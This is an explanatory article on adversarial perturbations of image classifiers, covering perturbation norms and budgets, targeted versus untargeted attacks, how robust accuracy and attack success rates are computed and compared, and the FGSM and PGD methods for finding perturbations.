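# How often small image perturbations cause classifier errors, and how this relates to forcing a chosen class

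## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what can it be made to do?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Some perturbations only have to cause any mistake, while others have to make the classifier output a class the attacker chose beforehand. Researchers have studied both kinds in neural networks since 2013. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) classifies both as evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model but not its training data.

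### From pixels to a predicted class

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, or 268,203 in all. A classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns one class from a fixed list. Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples* attacks a typical classifier, Inception v3, which learned 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

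The network passes the pixel values through many layers of arithmetic and ends with 1,000 scores, one for each class. These scores, called logits and written z₁, z₂, …, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into positive probabilities that add up to one, using the rule pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and that class is the prediction. To change the prediction, an attacker has to make a different class's logit the highest.

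The attacker's main tool is the gradient. If one raises the red value of a single pixel by a tiny amount, the change in the logit for "cat" divided by the change in the pixel value is the derivative of that logit with respect to that value. The gradient is the list of all 268,203 such derivatives for the image, and it shows which values to raise and which to lower to change the logit fastest. Attackers don't have to test the pixels one by one, because backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how to adjust a network's weights, can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this takes little computation. The attack then changes the image and leaves the weights fixed. In practice attackers often take the gradient of a loss, such as −log p for some label,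 which is large when the network gives that label a low probability p.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain how tiny changes to many pixel values can add up to a large effect. In a linear classifier, a logit is a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values, so adding a perturbation δ changes the logit by w·δ. If every pixel value moves by the same small amount ε, each in the direction of the sign of its weight, the logit changes by εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average magnitude of a weight. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the size of the image. For the photograph above, moving each value by 2/255 of its range shifts the logit by about 2,100 times the average weight magnitude. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they behave linearly enough over short distances for the same accumulation to occur. An attack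 based on the linear picture fools deep networks and needs little computation, which supports this hypothesis but does not prove it.

### Norms and budgets

"Small" needs a measure. If x is the original image and x + δ the altered one, a norm gives the size of δ as a single number. Two norms dominate the literature:

- L∞, the largest change to any single pixel value: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|
- L2, the Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

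The budget, ε, is the maximum size of the perturbation. Every pixel value in the altered image must also stay within the permitted range.

An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 then lets all the values change at once, each by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end anywhere between 112 and 128. With a budget of 4/255, it stays between 116 and 124.

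An L2 budget limits the overall length of a perturbation, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixel values or spread it over many. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 values. With an L2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could move one value by half the range or move every value by a little over two 8-bit levels. A perturbation that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times that budget. A budget therefore means little without its norm, and it also depends on the pixel scale. The ε of 0.007 in Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known ImageNet demonstration corresponds to a single 8-bit level, because the network they attacked used a different scale. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 0.25, a quarter of the range. They justified this by arguing that each pixel there is essentially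 ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits easily.

The budgets of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist attack, took them from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same throughout the allowed region. Whether the label stays the same is a judgement about what people see, which a norm captures only roughly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the L∞ region as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and called for fuller notions of it. *RobustBench* describes resistance to such perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

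*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), by contrast, argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong. Under the leaderboard's standard attack, even simple detectors pick out the altered CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, while other attacks with similar success are much harder to detect. This objection matters more for judging whether a real attacker would go unnoticed than for measuring how often a classifier errs within a stated budget, since the error occurs whether or not a detector flags the image.

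### Two goals, one inside the other

Let y be the true class of the image and t some other class, chosen in advance. In both cases the perturbation has to stay within the budget. What differs is the condition on the prediction:

- untargeted: argmaxₖ zₖ(x + δ) ≠ y
- targeted: argmaxₖ zₖ(x + δ) = t

Here argmax means the class with the highest logit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), a large comparison of attacks and defences, expresses the same two goals as C(x_adv) ≠ y and C(x_adv) = y*, where C is the classifier and y* is the chosen class.

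Since t is a wrong class, every perturbation that makes the classifier output t causes an error, but not every error produces t. Suppose the logits for a photograph of a cat are 9 for "cat", 7 for "lynx", 5 for "dog" and −2 for "guacamole". A perturbation that lowers "cat" to 7.5 and raises "lynx" to 8 causes an error, but not the one an attacker targeting "guacamole" wanted. An untargeted attack succeeds when any wrong class's logit exceeds the true class's, whereas a targeted attack needs the logit for t to exceed those of all other classes, of which ImageNet has 999.

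*Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* (2020) also suggests treating both goals as targeted and varying only the set of acceptable labels. The set holds one label for a targeted attack and all the wrong labels for an untargeted one. It follows that, for a given image and norm, the smallest perturbation that causes an error is never larger than the smallest one that reaches a chosen wrong class t, and the two are equal in size when t is the easiest wrong class to reach. Likewise, within a fixed perturbation budget, the share of correctly classified images that some perturbation can push into error is at least as large as the share that some perturbation can push into a chosen wrong class. Both statements concern the perturbations that exist, which an actual search may miss, and the size of the gap between the two goals in practice has to be measured.

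With two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal, because there is only one wrong answer. Some early research studied this case in filters that sort messages into spam and legitimate mail. Usage is still loose. For example, NIST introduces adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to any class he chooses, which is the targeted goal, but a page later counts untargeted attacks among the methods for producing them. Readers can't tell from the words "was fooled" alone whether an attack forced a chosen class or just caused an error.

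Athalye's demonstration is an example of the stricter one. He starts from a photograph of a cat that Inception v3 classifies correctly, and arbitrarily picks "guacamole" as the target. His program repeatedly changes the pixels along the gradient that raises the probability of "guacamole", and after each step limits every pixel value to within 2/255 of the original. The loss he prints is −log p for the target class, which gives a probability of about 1.5% at step 10, 56% at step 20 and 99% at step 100. The result looks the same as the original photograph, but rotating it by 22.5 degrees spoiled the effect. When Athalye allowed changes of up to 8/255 and optimised over random rotations, the picture kept its "guacamole" label when he rotated it. He used one image and one network, so the demonstration shows that a chosen class can be forced, but not how often.

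### The first examples aimed at a chosen class

Attacks on simpler classifiers are older than this. NIST traces them to theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with discovering a gradient-based method independently in 2013. The phrase "adversarial examples", and the demonstration on deep image classifiers, come from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a network that generalises well to be stable in the immediate neighbourhood of an image, since an imperceptible change does not normally alter what the image shows. To test this they set up an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a label l:

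minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the perturbation, f(x + r) the predicted class and m the number of pixel values. The formal problem fixes the label l in advance, so the attack is targeted, although the paper's abstract describes the perturbations as the result of maximising the network's prediction error, which sounds untargeted. It is also a minimum-norm attack, meaning the goal is to find the smallest perturbation that works, rather than one that stays within a set limit on its size.

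Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues solved an easier one. They minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), where the first term penalises the size of the change and the second penalises any failure to reach the label l. They used L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and searched over the weight c until the altered image received that label. This method only approximates the smallest perturbation, so the sizes they report are upper limits on the smallest possible size.

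Szegedy and colleagues' best-known pictures show altered images that fool AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet. They printed photographs that AlexNet classified correctly beside altered versions that look identical, and AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They state that they chose the examples strictly at random and did not select among them afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. If they used the same formula as in their digit experiments, this is the root mean square change in pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to about 1.7 levels out of 255.

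For the MNIST digits they reported the average distortion at which a model's accuracy on the training images fell to zero:

| Model | Error on ordinary test digits | Average distortion | In 8-bit levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 | 16 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 | 26 |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 0.14 | 36 |
| Network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 15 |
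| Network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 17 |
| Autoencoder with a linear classifier on top | 1.9% | 0.086 | 22 |

Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training. The model that took the largest distortion to fool was also by far the worst at classifying unaltered digits. The distortions are roughly ten to twenty times as large as the one in the ostrich example, again assuming both were calculated with the same formula. A difference in this direction would be expected from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about the number of pixels, since an MNIST digit has only 784 values, but the networks and data differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test that argument.

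The founding paper already mixed the two goals, because it searched for changes that would produce a chosen label but its score for the digits counted only errors. Zero accuracy means that no altered digit received its true label, and the tables do not show which label each one received instead. The paper's finding was how small the changes were. Complete success means little by itself when there is no limit on size, since an attacker could then replace the photograph with one of the chosen class, such as an ostrich.

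The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. On the network with two layers of 100 units, a computed distortion of 0.058 caused every training digit to be misclassified, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of digits. In another test, the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. These results fit the linear argument, in which the effects of random noise on a weighted sum cancel on average, while those of a computed perturbation all shift the sum in the same direction.

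Szegedy and colleagues suggested instead that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, somewhat as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They said they did not deeply understand how often such examples appear, and left the question to later research.

### What the attacker knows, and training against attacks

The L-BFGS search requires the gradient, which the attacker computes using the network's architecture and weights. In a white-box attack like this one, the attacker knows both of these and any defence as well. Few real attackers know this much, but NIST explains that assuming they do tests a system against the worst case.

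A black-box attacker sees only what the model returns. Dong and colleagues distinguish three types of black-box attack: those that use the output probabilities, those that use only the predicted class, and those that compute the perturbation on a substitute model in the hope that it also works on the real one. Both white-box and black-box attackers can aim for either an error or a chosen class.

The most durable defense against these attacks has been adversarial training, in which the developer computes perturbations against the network as it trains and teaches it to label the perturbed images correctly. Szegedy and colleagues tried an early form on MNIST, mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary digits, but their search was too slow for wide use. Goodfellow and colleagues made it practical with a one-step attack. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, adversarial training cut the error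 rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack, and a stronger search might have found more errors. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%.

Mądry and colleagues later wrote the idea as a problem in two layers:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches the allowed set S for the perturbation that most increases the loss L on the true label y. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to minimize that loss, averaged over the data. The inner search is untargeted, since it only pushes the prediction away from y. But if no allowed perturbation can move the prediction off y, none can move it to a chosen class t, so full protection against untargeted attacks would also cover targeted ones. In practice the protection is partial. According to NIST, adversarial training is also resource-intensive, because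 the developer must keep generating new attacks as the network changes, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

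## How is the rate of misclassification calculated?

Szegedy and colleagues measured how far they had to alter digits before a network got all of them wrong. Most later evaluations instead limit the size of the change and count how many images an attack causes a classifier to misclassify within that limit. The misclassification rate is this count divided by a total number of images, but papers differ on which images they include in the total.

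### Clean accuracy, attack success rate and robust accuracy

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, define three rates for a test set of N images:

- clean accuracy: the share of all N images that the classifier labels correctly before any attack
- attack success rate: the share of those correctly labelled images that the attack turns into errors
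- robust accuracy: the share of all N images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack

Let K be the number of images the classifier gets right at first, and F the number of these that the attack flips. Clean accuracy is K/N and the success rate is F/K. After the attack, K − F images are still right, so robust accuracy is (K − F)/N, which equals (K/N) × (1 − F/K). In words:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

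The derivation assumes that the attack perturbs only the images the classifier already gets right. If the evaluator perturbs the others too, the classifier might get a few of them right by accident, and the equation would then hold only approximately.

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it misclassify 300 of those 800. Clean accuracy is 80%, the attack's success rate is 300/800 = 37.5%, and robust accuracy is 500/1,000 = 50%, which equals 0.8 × (1 − 0.375).

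If a targeted attack on the same 800 images changes the prediction on 200, but only 80 of these end up in the chosen class, the error rate is 25% and the targeted success rate is 10%. The classifier puts the other 120 images in some third class. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) calls such an outcome "semi-successful" and leaves it out of the targeted success rate. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues also aim some attacks at particular classes, but they are looking for errors of any kind and would count all 200.

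With other denominators the same two runs give quite different figures:

| What the evaluator counts | Number | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the untargeted attack causes | 300 | 800 initially correct | 37.5% |
| Errors the untargeted attack causes | 300 | all 1,000 | 30% |
| All wrong answers after the untargeted attack | 500 | all 1,000 | 50% |
| Errors the targeted attack causes | 200 | 800 initially correct | 25% |
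| Images that reach the chosen class | 80 | 800 initially correct | 10% |
| Images that reach the chosen class | 80 | all 1,000 | 8% |
| Images that reach the chosen class | 80 | 200 changed predictions | 40% |

Dong and colleagues divide successes by the initially correct images for untargeted attacks and by all test images for targeted ones. Their targeted rate also counts images that the classifier had wrong from the start. If the attack in the example also reached the chosen class on 40 of the 200 initially misclassified images, their formula would give 120/1,000 = 12%. The difference between their two success rates therefore doesn't measure how much harder it is to force a chosen class than to cause any error, because part of it comes from the different denominators.

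Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether the original image has to be classified correctly. They ask evaluators to always report clean accuracy, which lets readers convert an untargeted success rate into robust accuracy and back. Converting a targeted rate, like the 12% above, also requires knowing how many of the successful attacks were on images the classifier already got wrong.

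The choice of rate can change which of two models looks better. Dong and colleagues tested two defended CIFAR-10 classifiers with DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, at 8/255. The first, trained so that some of its robustness can be proved, had a clean accuracy of 66.3% and a robust accuracy of 32.9%. The second, which averages its predictions over random noise, had 86.1% and 35.9%. By the equation above, the attack succeeded on about 50% of the images the first model had classified correctly and 58% of those the second had. So the second model classified more images correctly under attack, but lost a larger share of its original correct answers. Under another attack in the same comparison, the first model's robust accuracy was 34.3% and the second's was 23.5%, so the first did better on both measures.

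### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Whatever the denominator, an evaluator has to decide when an altered image counts as an error. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in the literature. Write f(x) for the class the classifier predicts, c(x) for the true class, and x′ for the altered image. All three look at f(x′), but they compare it with different things:

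- changed prediction: f(x′) ≠ f(x), the classifier's own earlier answer
- error region: f(x′) ≠ c(x′), the true class of the altered image
- corrupted instance: f(x′) ≠ c(x), the true class of the original image

The three definitions agree under two assumptions. If the classifier labels the original image correctly, then f(x) = c(x), and the first definition matches the third. If the perturbation doesn't change the image's true class, then c(x′) = c(x), and the second matches the third. Both assumptions are usually reasonable for small changes to images that a good classifier labels correctly.

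At a budget of zero, the input cannot change, so the error rate is 0% under the changed-prediction definition. Under the other two, it is the ordinary error rate, which is 20% in the example above. A perfect classifier has no error region, so it has no adversarial examples under the second definition, but it can still fail under the other two. If an alteration turns a cat into a dog, the classifier outputs "dog", which differs from both its earlier prediction and the original label.

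Diochnos and colleagues show how much the definitions can disagree in a toy problem, where each input is a random string of bits and the true answer is "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the true answer depends on 2 bits, but the classifier has learned to require those 2 and 18 others. By their formula, an attacker needs to flip 10 bits on average to change the prediction, since about half of the 20 bits are 0 in a typical string. Their bound for reaching the error region, where the prediction differs from the true answer, is at most 3 flips. The attacker can set the 2 relevant bits to 1, making the true answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no", and the changed-prediction definition misses this error because the prediction stays the same.

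Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason. Image benchmarks can't easily use it because nobody relabels the altered images, so the benchmarks keep the original labels. Robust accuracy as defined above is therefore one minus the error rate under the corrupted-instance definition, as Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out. It measures real mistakes only if the perturbation doesn't change the true label.

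### One budget or the whole curve

Each of these rates belongs to a single budget. For a fuller picture, let d(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds that causes an error on image x, with d(x) = 0 if the classifier is wrong to begin with. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images with a larger d(x):

ρ(ε) = (1/N) Σ 1[d(x) > ε]

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The curve starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and falls as the budget grows. The error rate at each budget is 1 − ρ(ε). One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, since the evaluator only has to sort the resulting distances. For attacks that work within a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each image.

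Curves for different models can cross. Dong and colleagues compared PGD-AT and TRADES, two forms of adversarial training, and found TRADES more accurate at an L∞ budget of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15. A budget of 0.15 is about 38 levels out of 255, far above the standard 8, so this crossing hardly matters when choosing between the two at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget for 30 defended classifiers and found that 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the L2 ranking, while all ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the L∞ ranking. Only four of those CIFAR-10 models had been trained specifically against L2 attacks, so the pool is unusually mixed. Under L∞, just one pair of curves crossed above the standard budget, which suggests that most of the changes in the ImageNet ranking happen at smaller budgets, where differences in clean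 accuracy still have the most influence.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the curve until the attack succeeds on every image. For attacks with no size limit, they recommend reporting the distortion instead of the success rate.

### Summaries of the curve

A common way to reduce the curve to one number is the median of d(x). This is the budget at which robust accuracy drops to one half, provided that the median covers all images, including those with d(x) = 0. Dong and colleagues list it next to robust accuracy at 8/255, which is 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. These are some of their 2019 results on CIFAR-10 for BIM, an untargeted attack that takes repeated small gradient steps:

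| Classifier | Median minimum L∞ norm | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDefense (penalises small adversarial distances in training) | 0.001 | 0.0% |
| Undefended ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression before classifying | 0.008 | 3.2% |
| ADP (several networks trained to differ) | 0.008 | 12.2% |
| PGD-AT | 0.030 | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 0.037 | 56.8% |

PGD-AT has a median just under 0.031 and an accuracy just under 50%, and TRADES is above both values, as the definition requires. Elsewhere in the table, models can match on one measure and differ on the other. The first two models have the same accuracy, but one has a median twice as large (to the precision given). JPEG compression and ADP have the same median, but ADP classifies nearly four times as many images correctly at the standard budget.

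Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use a point further along the curve, the distortion at which an attack succeeds on 90% of images. They measure distortion as the mean square error, ‖δ‖₂²/n for an image with n values, and call this threshold MSE90. On photographs of 30 kinds of food at 64 by 64 pixels, it was 0.0000135 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.000316 for an adversarially trained one. The square roots correspond to typical changes of about 0.9 levels out of 255 for the first and 4.5 for the second. MSE90 does not measure how hard the remaining 10% of images are to attack.

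The mean of d(x) takes every image into account. It equals the area under the robust accuracy curve, because each image adds 1/N to the height of the curve until ε reaches its d(x). Scionis and colleagues rank models by this area, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that matches, on every image, the best distance achieved by any model in the pool. (They score attacks similarly, by how close they come to the best result from a pool of attacks.) Ranking by area doesn't require choosing a budget, but it still requires choosing a norm, and a few images that withstand very large perturbations can raise a model's score substantially.

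An earlier pair of measures keeps the budget. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, write ρ(f, x) for the distance from x to the nearest image with a different prediction, and define:

- adversarial frequency: Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε], how often the prediction can change within the budget
- adversarial severity: E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε], the average distance over just those images

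A smaller severity is worse because it means that errors lie closer to the original image. With an L∞ budget of 20 levels out of 255, Bastani and colleagues estimated a frequency of 7.15% and a severity of 12.4 levels for LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits. A larger network for CIFAR-10 failed far more often and after much smaller changes, with a frequency of 61.5% and a severity of 2.82 levels. Both measures use the changed-prediction definition, under which a stable wrong answer counts as robust. This makes little difference for LeNet, which classified 99.08% of the digits correctly, but it matters more for the CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified almost 9% of unaltered images.

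Severity is hard to interpret alone because it can fall even when no image has become easier to attack. Suppose two images have distances of 5 and 19 levels, so that the severity is 12. If training raises the second distance to 21, beyond the budget, that image drops out of the average and the severity falls to 5. When Bastani and colleagues retrained LeNet for two rounds on adversarial examples from their own search, the frequency improved, falling to 5.03%. The severity fell from 12.4 to 11.7, which looks like a deterioration but need not be one. They treat frequency as the more important of the two measures. Later, *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) used "severity" for the expected minimum distance over all images, with no budget, so figures under the two definitions are not comparable.

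### Which class to aim at

A targeted rate also depends on how the evaluator picks the target. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes three cases. In the average case, the target is a random wrong class. In the attacker's best and worst cases, the evaluator attacks every wrong class and reports the result for the easiest or the hardest one. On ImageNet that would mean 999 attacks per image, so the paper samples 100 targets. The evaluator can also target the least likely class, to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers using both random and least likely targets, and came to similar conclusions about the models with each.

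The "hardest" target class can be chosen once for the whole test set or separately for each image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues choose it for the whole set. They compute each target class's success rate over all the test images, then report the average over classes and the rate for the most difficult class. Suppose an attacker can get image A classified as "lynx" but not "truck", and image B as "truck" but not "lynx". Each target class has a success rate of 50%, so the rate for the hardest class over the whole set is also 50%. Choosing the hardest class for each image gives a rate of 0%, and choosing the easiest for each gives 100%.

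Some images have to be left out of a targeted rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues exclude images that truly belong to the target class, since predicting it would be correct, and images that the classifier already assigns to it, since they would count as successes without any perturbation. If 10 of the 200 misclassified images in the earlier example were already assigned to the target class, an attacker who changed nothing would score 1% over the full 1,000 images. The effect is larger when the evaluator picks the easiest class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* points out that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, 20% of images need no change in this best case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues keep images that the classifier mistakes for a third class, so their targeted rates cover a slightly different set of images from their untargeted ones.

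### Combining several attacks

When evaluators run several attacks on each image, Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends first checking whether any attack succeeded on each image and then averaging over the images. The common practice is instead to compute an error rate for each attack and report the highest. If one attack flips 300 of the 800 correctly classified images and a second flips 280, of which 120 are new, the highest single rate is 37.5% but the combined rate is 420/800 = 52.5%. If 100 attacks each broke a different 1% of the images, the highest single rate would be 1% and the combined rate would be 100%.

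Strong attacks tend to overlap far more than this in the images they succeed on. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks behind the RobustBench rankings. On six adversarially defended CIFAR-10 models, combining the four attacks image by image gave a robust accuracy at most 0.24 percentage points below that of the best single attack, and on four of the six the difference was 0.02 points or less. Averaging in the wrong order matters most when the attacks are weak on different images.

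### Sampling error and rankings

A measured rate also varies with the images that happen to be in the test set. If they are a random sample of n images and the true rate is p, about 95% of measured rates fall within this distance of p:

± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 50%, this margin is about ±3 percentage points for 1,000 images and ±1 for 10,000. Dong and colleagues used 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, so the margins on their ImageNet rates are about three times as wide. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* used 500 images for its untargeted attacks and 300 for its targeted ones, so its margins are at most ±4.4 and ±5.7 points. For success rates, n is the number of images attacked. The 37.5% in the worked example is based on 800 images and has a margin of ±3.4 points.

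These margins are often wider than the gaps between models ranked next to each other. The six CIFAR-10 models in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* had robust accuracies of 59.53%, 56.03%, 54.92%, 53.42%, 52.84% and 49.25%. Even with 10,000 test images, the margins on the fourth and fifth figures are each larger than the 0.58-point gap between them.

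Comparing two margins overstates the uncertainty, though, if both models are tested on the same images, because an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The uncertainty in the difference then comes only from images that exactly one model gets right. If that happens on 10% of 10,000 images, the margin on a small difference is about ±0.6 points, so a gap of 0.58 points is still slightly too small to show which model is better. With 1,000 images, the margin would be about ±2 points. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* used a common set of 1,000 images for all its models, but then excluded the images each model misclassified without any perturbation. Its success rates therefore cover somewhat different images for each model, and a less accurate model is probably scored on easier ones.

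A test on 1,000 images can therefore separate models that are several percentage points apart, but the order of models with closer scores may be due to chance. The same applies to the changes in ranking that Scionis and colleagues found, since they used 1,000 images per model. The margins of error reflect only the choice of images. They do not account for errors that the attack failed to find, and a larger test set would not reveal those errors either.

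## How are perturbations that cause errors found?

A misclassification rate is the share of images on which a search finds an error, so it depends on the quality of the search. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has too many altered versions within 8/255 to check them all, so attackers mostly follow gradients instead. The simplest method takes one step, stronger ones take many, and some look for the smallest change that causes an error.

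### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient of the training loss J once and changes every pixel value by the full budget:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the true class. The sign function keeps only the direction of each derivative, +1 or −1. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixel values, this perturbation would raise the loss as much as any change within the L∞ limit could.

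Suppose a linear classifier takes four pixel values, x = (0.4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3), and has weights w = (3, −2, 1, −1). Its score is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.2, where a positive score means "3" and a negative one means "7". If each value can change by at most 0.05, changing only the most heavily weighted one lowers the score by 0.15, to 0.05, and the answer is still "3". Changing all four against the signs of their weights lowers the score by 0.05 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.35, to −0.15, and the answer becomes "7". For an MNIST digit, which has 784 values, and weights of the same average magnitude, changing each value by about 0.00026 would also shift the score by 0.35.

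For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the best possible L∞ perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and at a budget of 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. With more classes or more layers the method is only an approximation, but it still caused errors on most images:

| Classifier | Images | ε | Error rate | Mean confidence in the wrong answers |
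|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

In a maxout network, each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. These figures are mainly of historical interest because the classifiers had no defence and the MNIST budget is about eight times the 8/255 that later became standard for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget isn't on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, because preprocessing had given the values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

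*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis that deep networks are close to linear over short distances. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They did not, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more regions than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

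That conclusion is fair against the strict version of the linear picture, but a path can cross many regions without the logit's slope along it changing much. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to an adversarial example aimed at a chosen class. The logit of that class rose almost linearly along the line, with a correlation above 0.9 on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their networks and attack were different, so the two results can't be compared directly. Together, the results suggest that the linear picture, though wrong in detail, roughly describes how a logit changes on the way to an error.

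### Many steps: projected gradient descent

A gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the attacker computes it. After a full step of ε, some of the signs may have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
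2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations.
5. Restart from a new random point, and count the image as an error if any run succeeds.

Steps 2 and 3 together are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

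where Π is the projection. For L∞ this just means clipping. With a budget of 8 levels, a run might start a pixel value of 120 at 125 and move it by 2 levels to 127. The next step would take it to 129, and clipping returns it to 128, the highest value allowed. If its derivative later changes sign, the value moves down again, which FGSM has no chance to do. For L2, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length and shortens the perturbation whenever it is too long. With a budget of 0.5, a perturbation of length 0.6 keeps its direction and shrinks by a factor of 5/6.

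Random starts and restarts matter because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the budget, and following the gradient leads only to a nearby one. Mądry and colleagues examined these peaks by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. Yet their heights were nearly the same, and no run found an exceptionally high one. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient would not have reached them.

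From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better peaks than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 classifier. A later, more careful version of PGD with the same kind of loss left 44.75% of test images correctly classified, and adding three other attacks lowered that only to 44.04%. Croce and Hein report both figures in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, where they also found classifiers on which PGD misses most of the errors. They attribute PGD's failures mainly to its fixed step size and to the loss.

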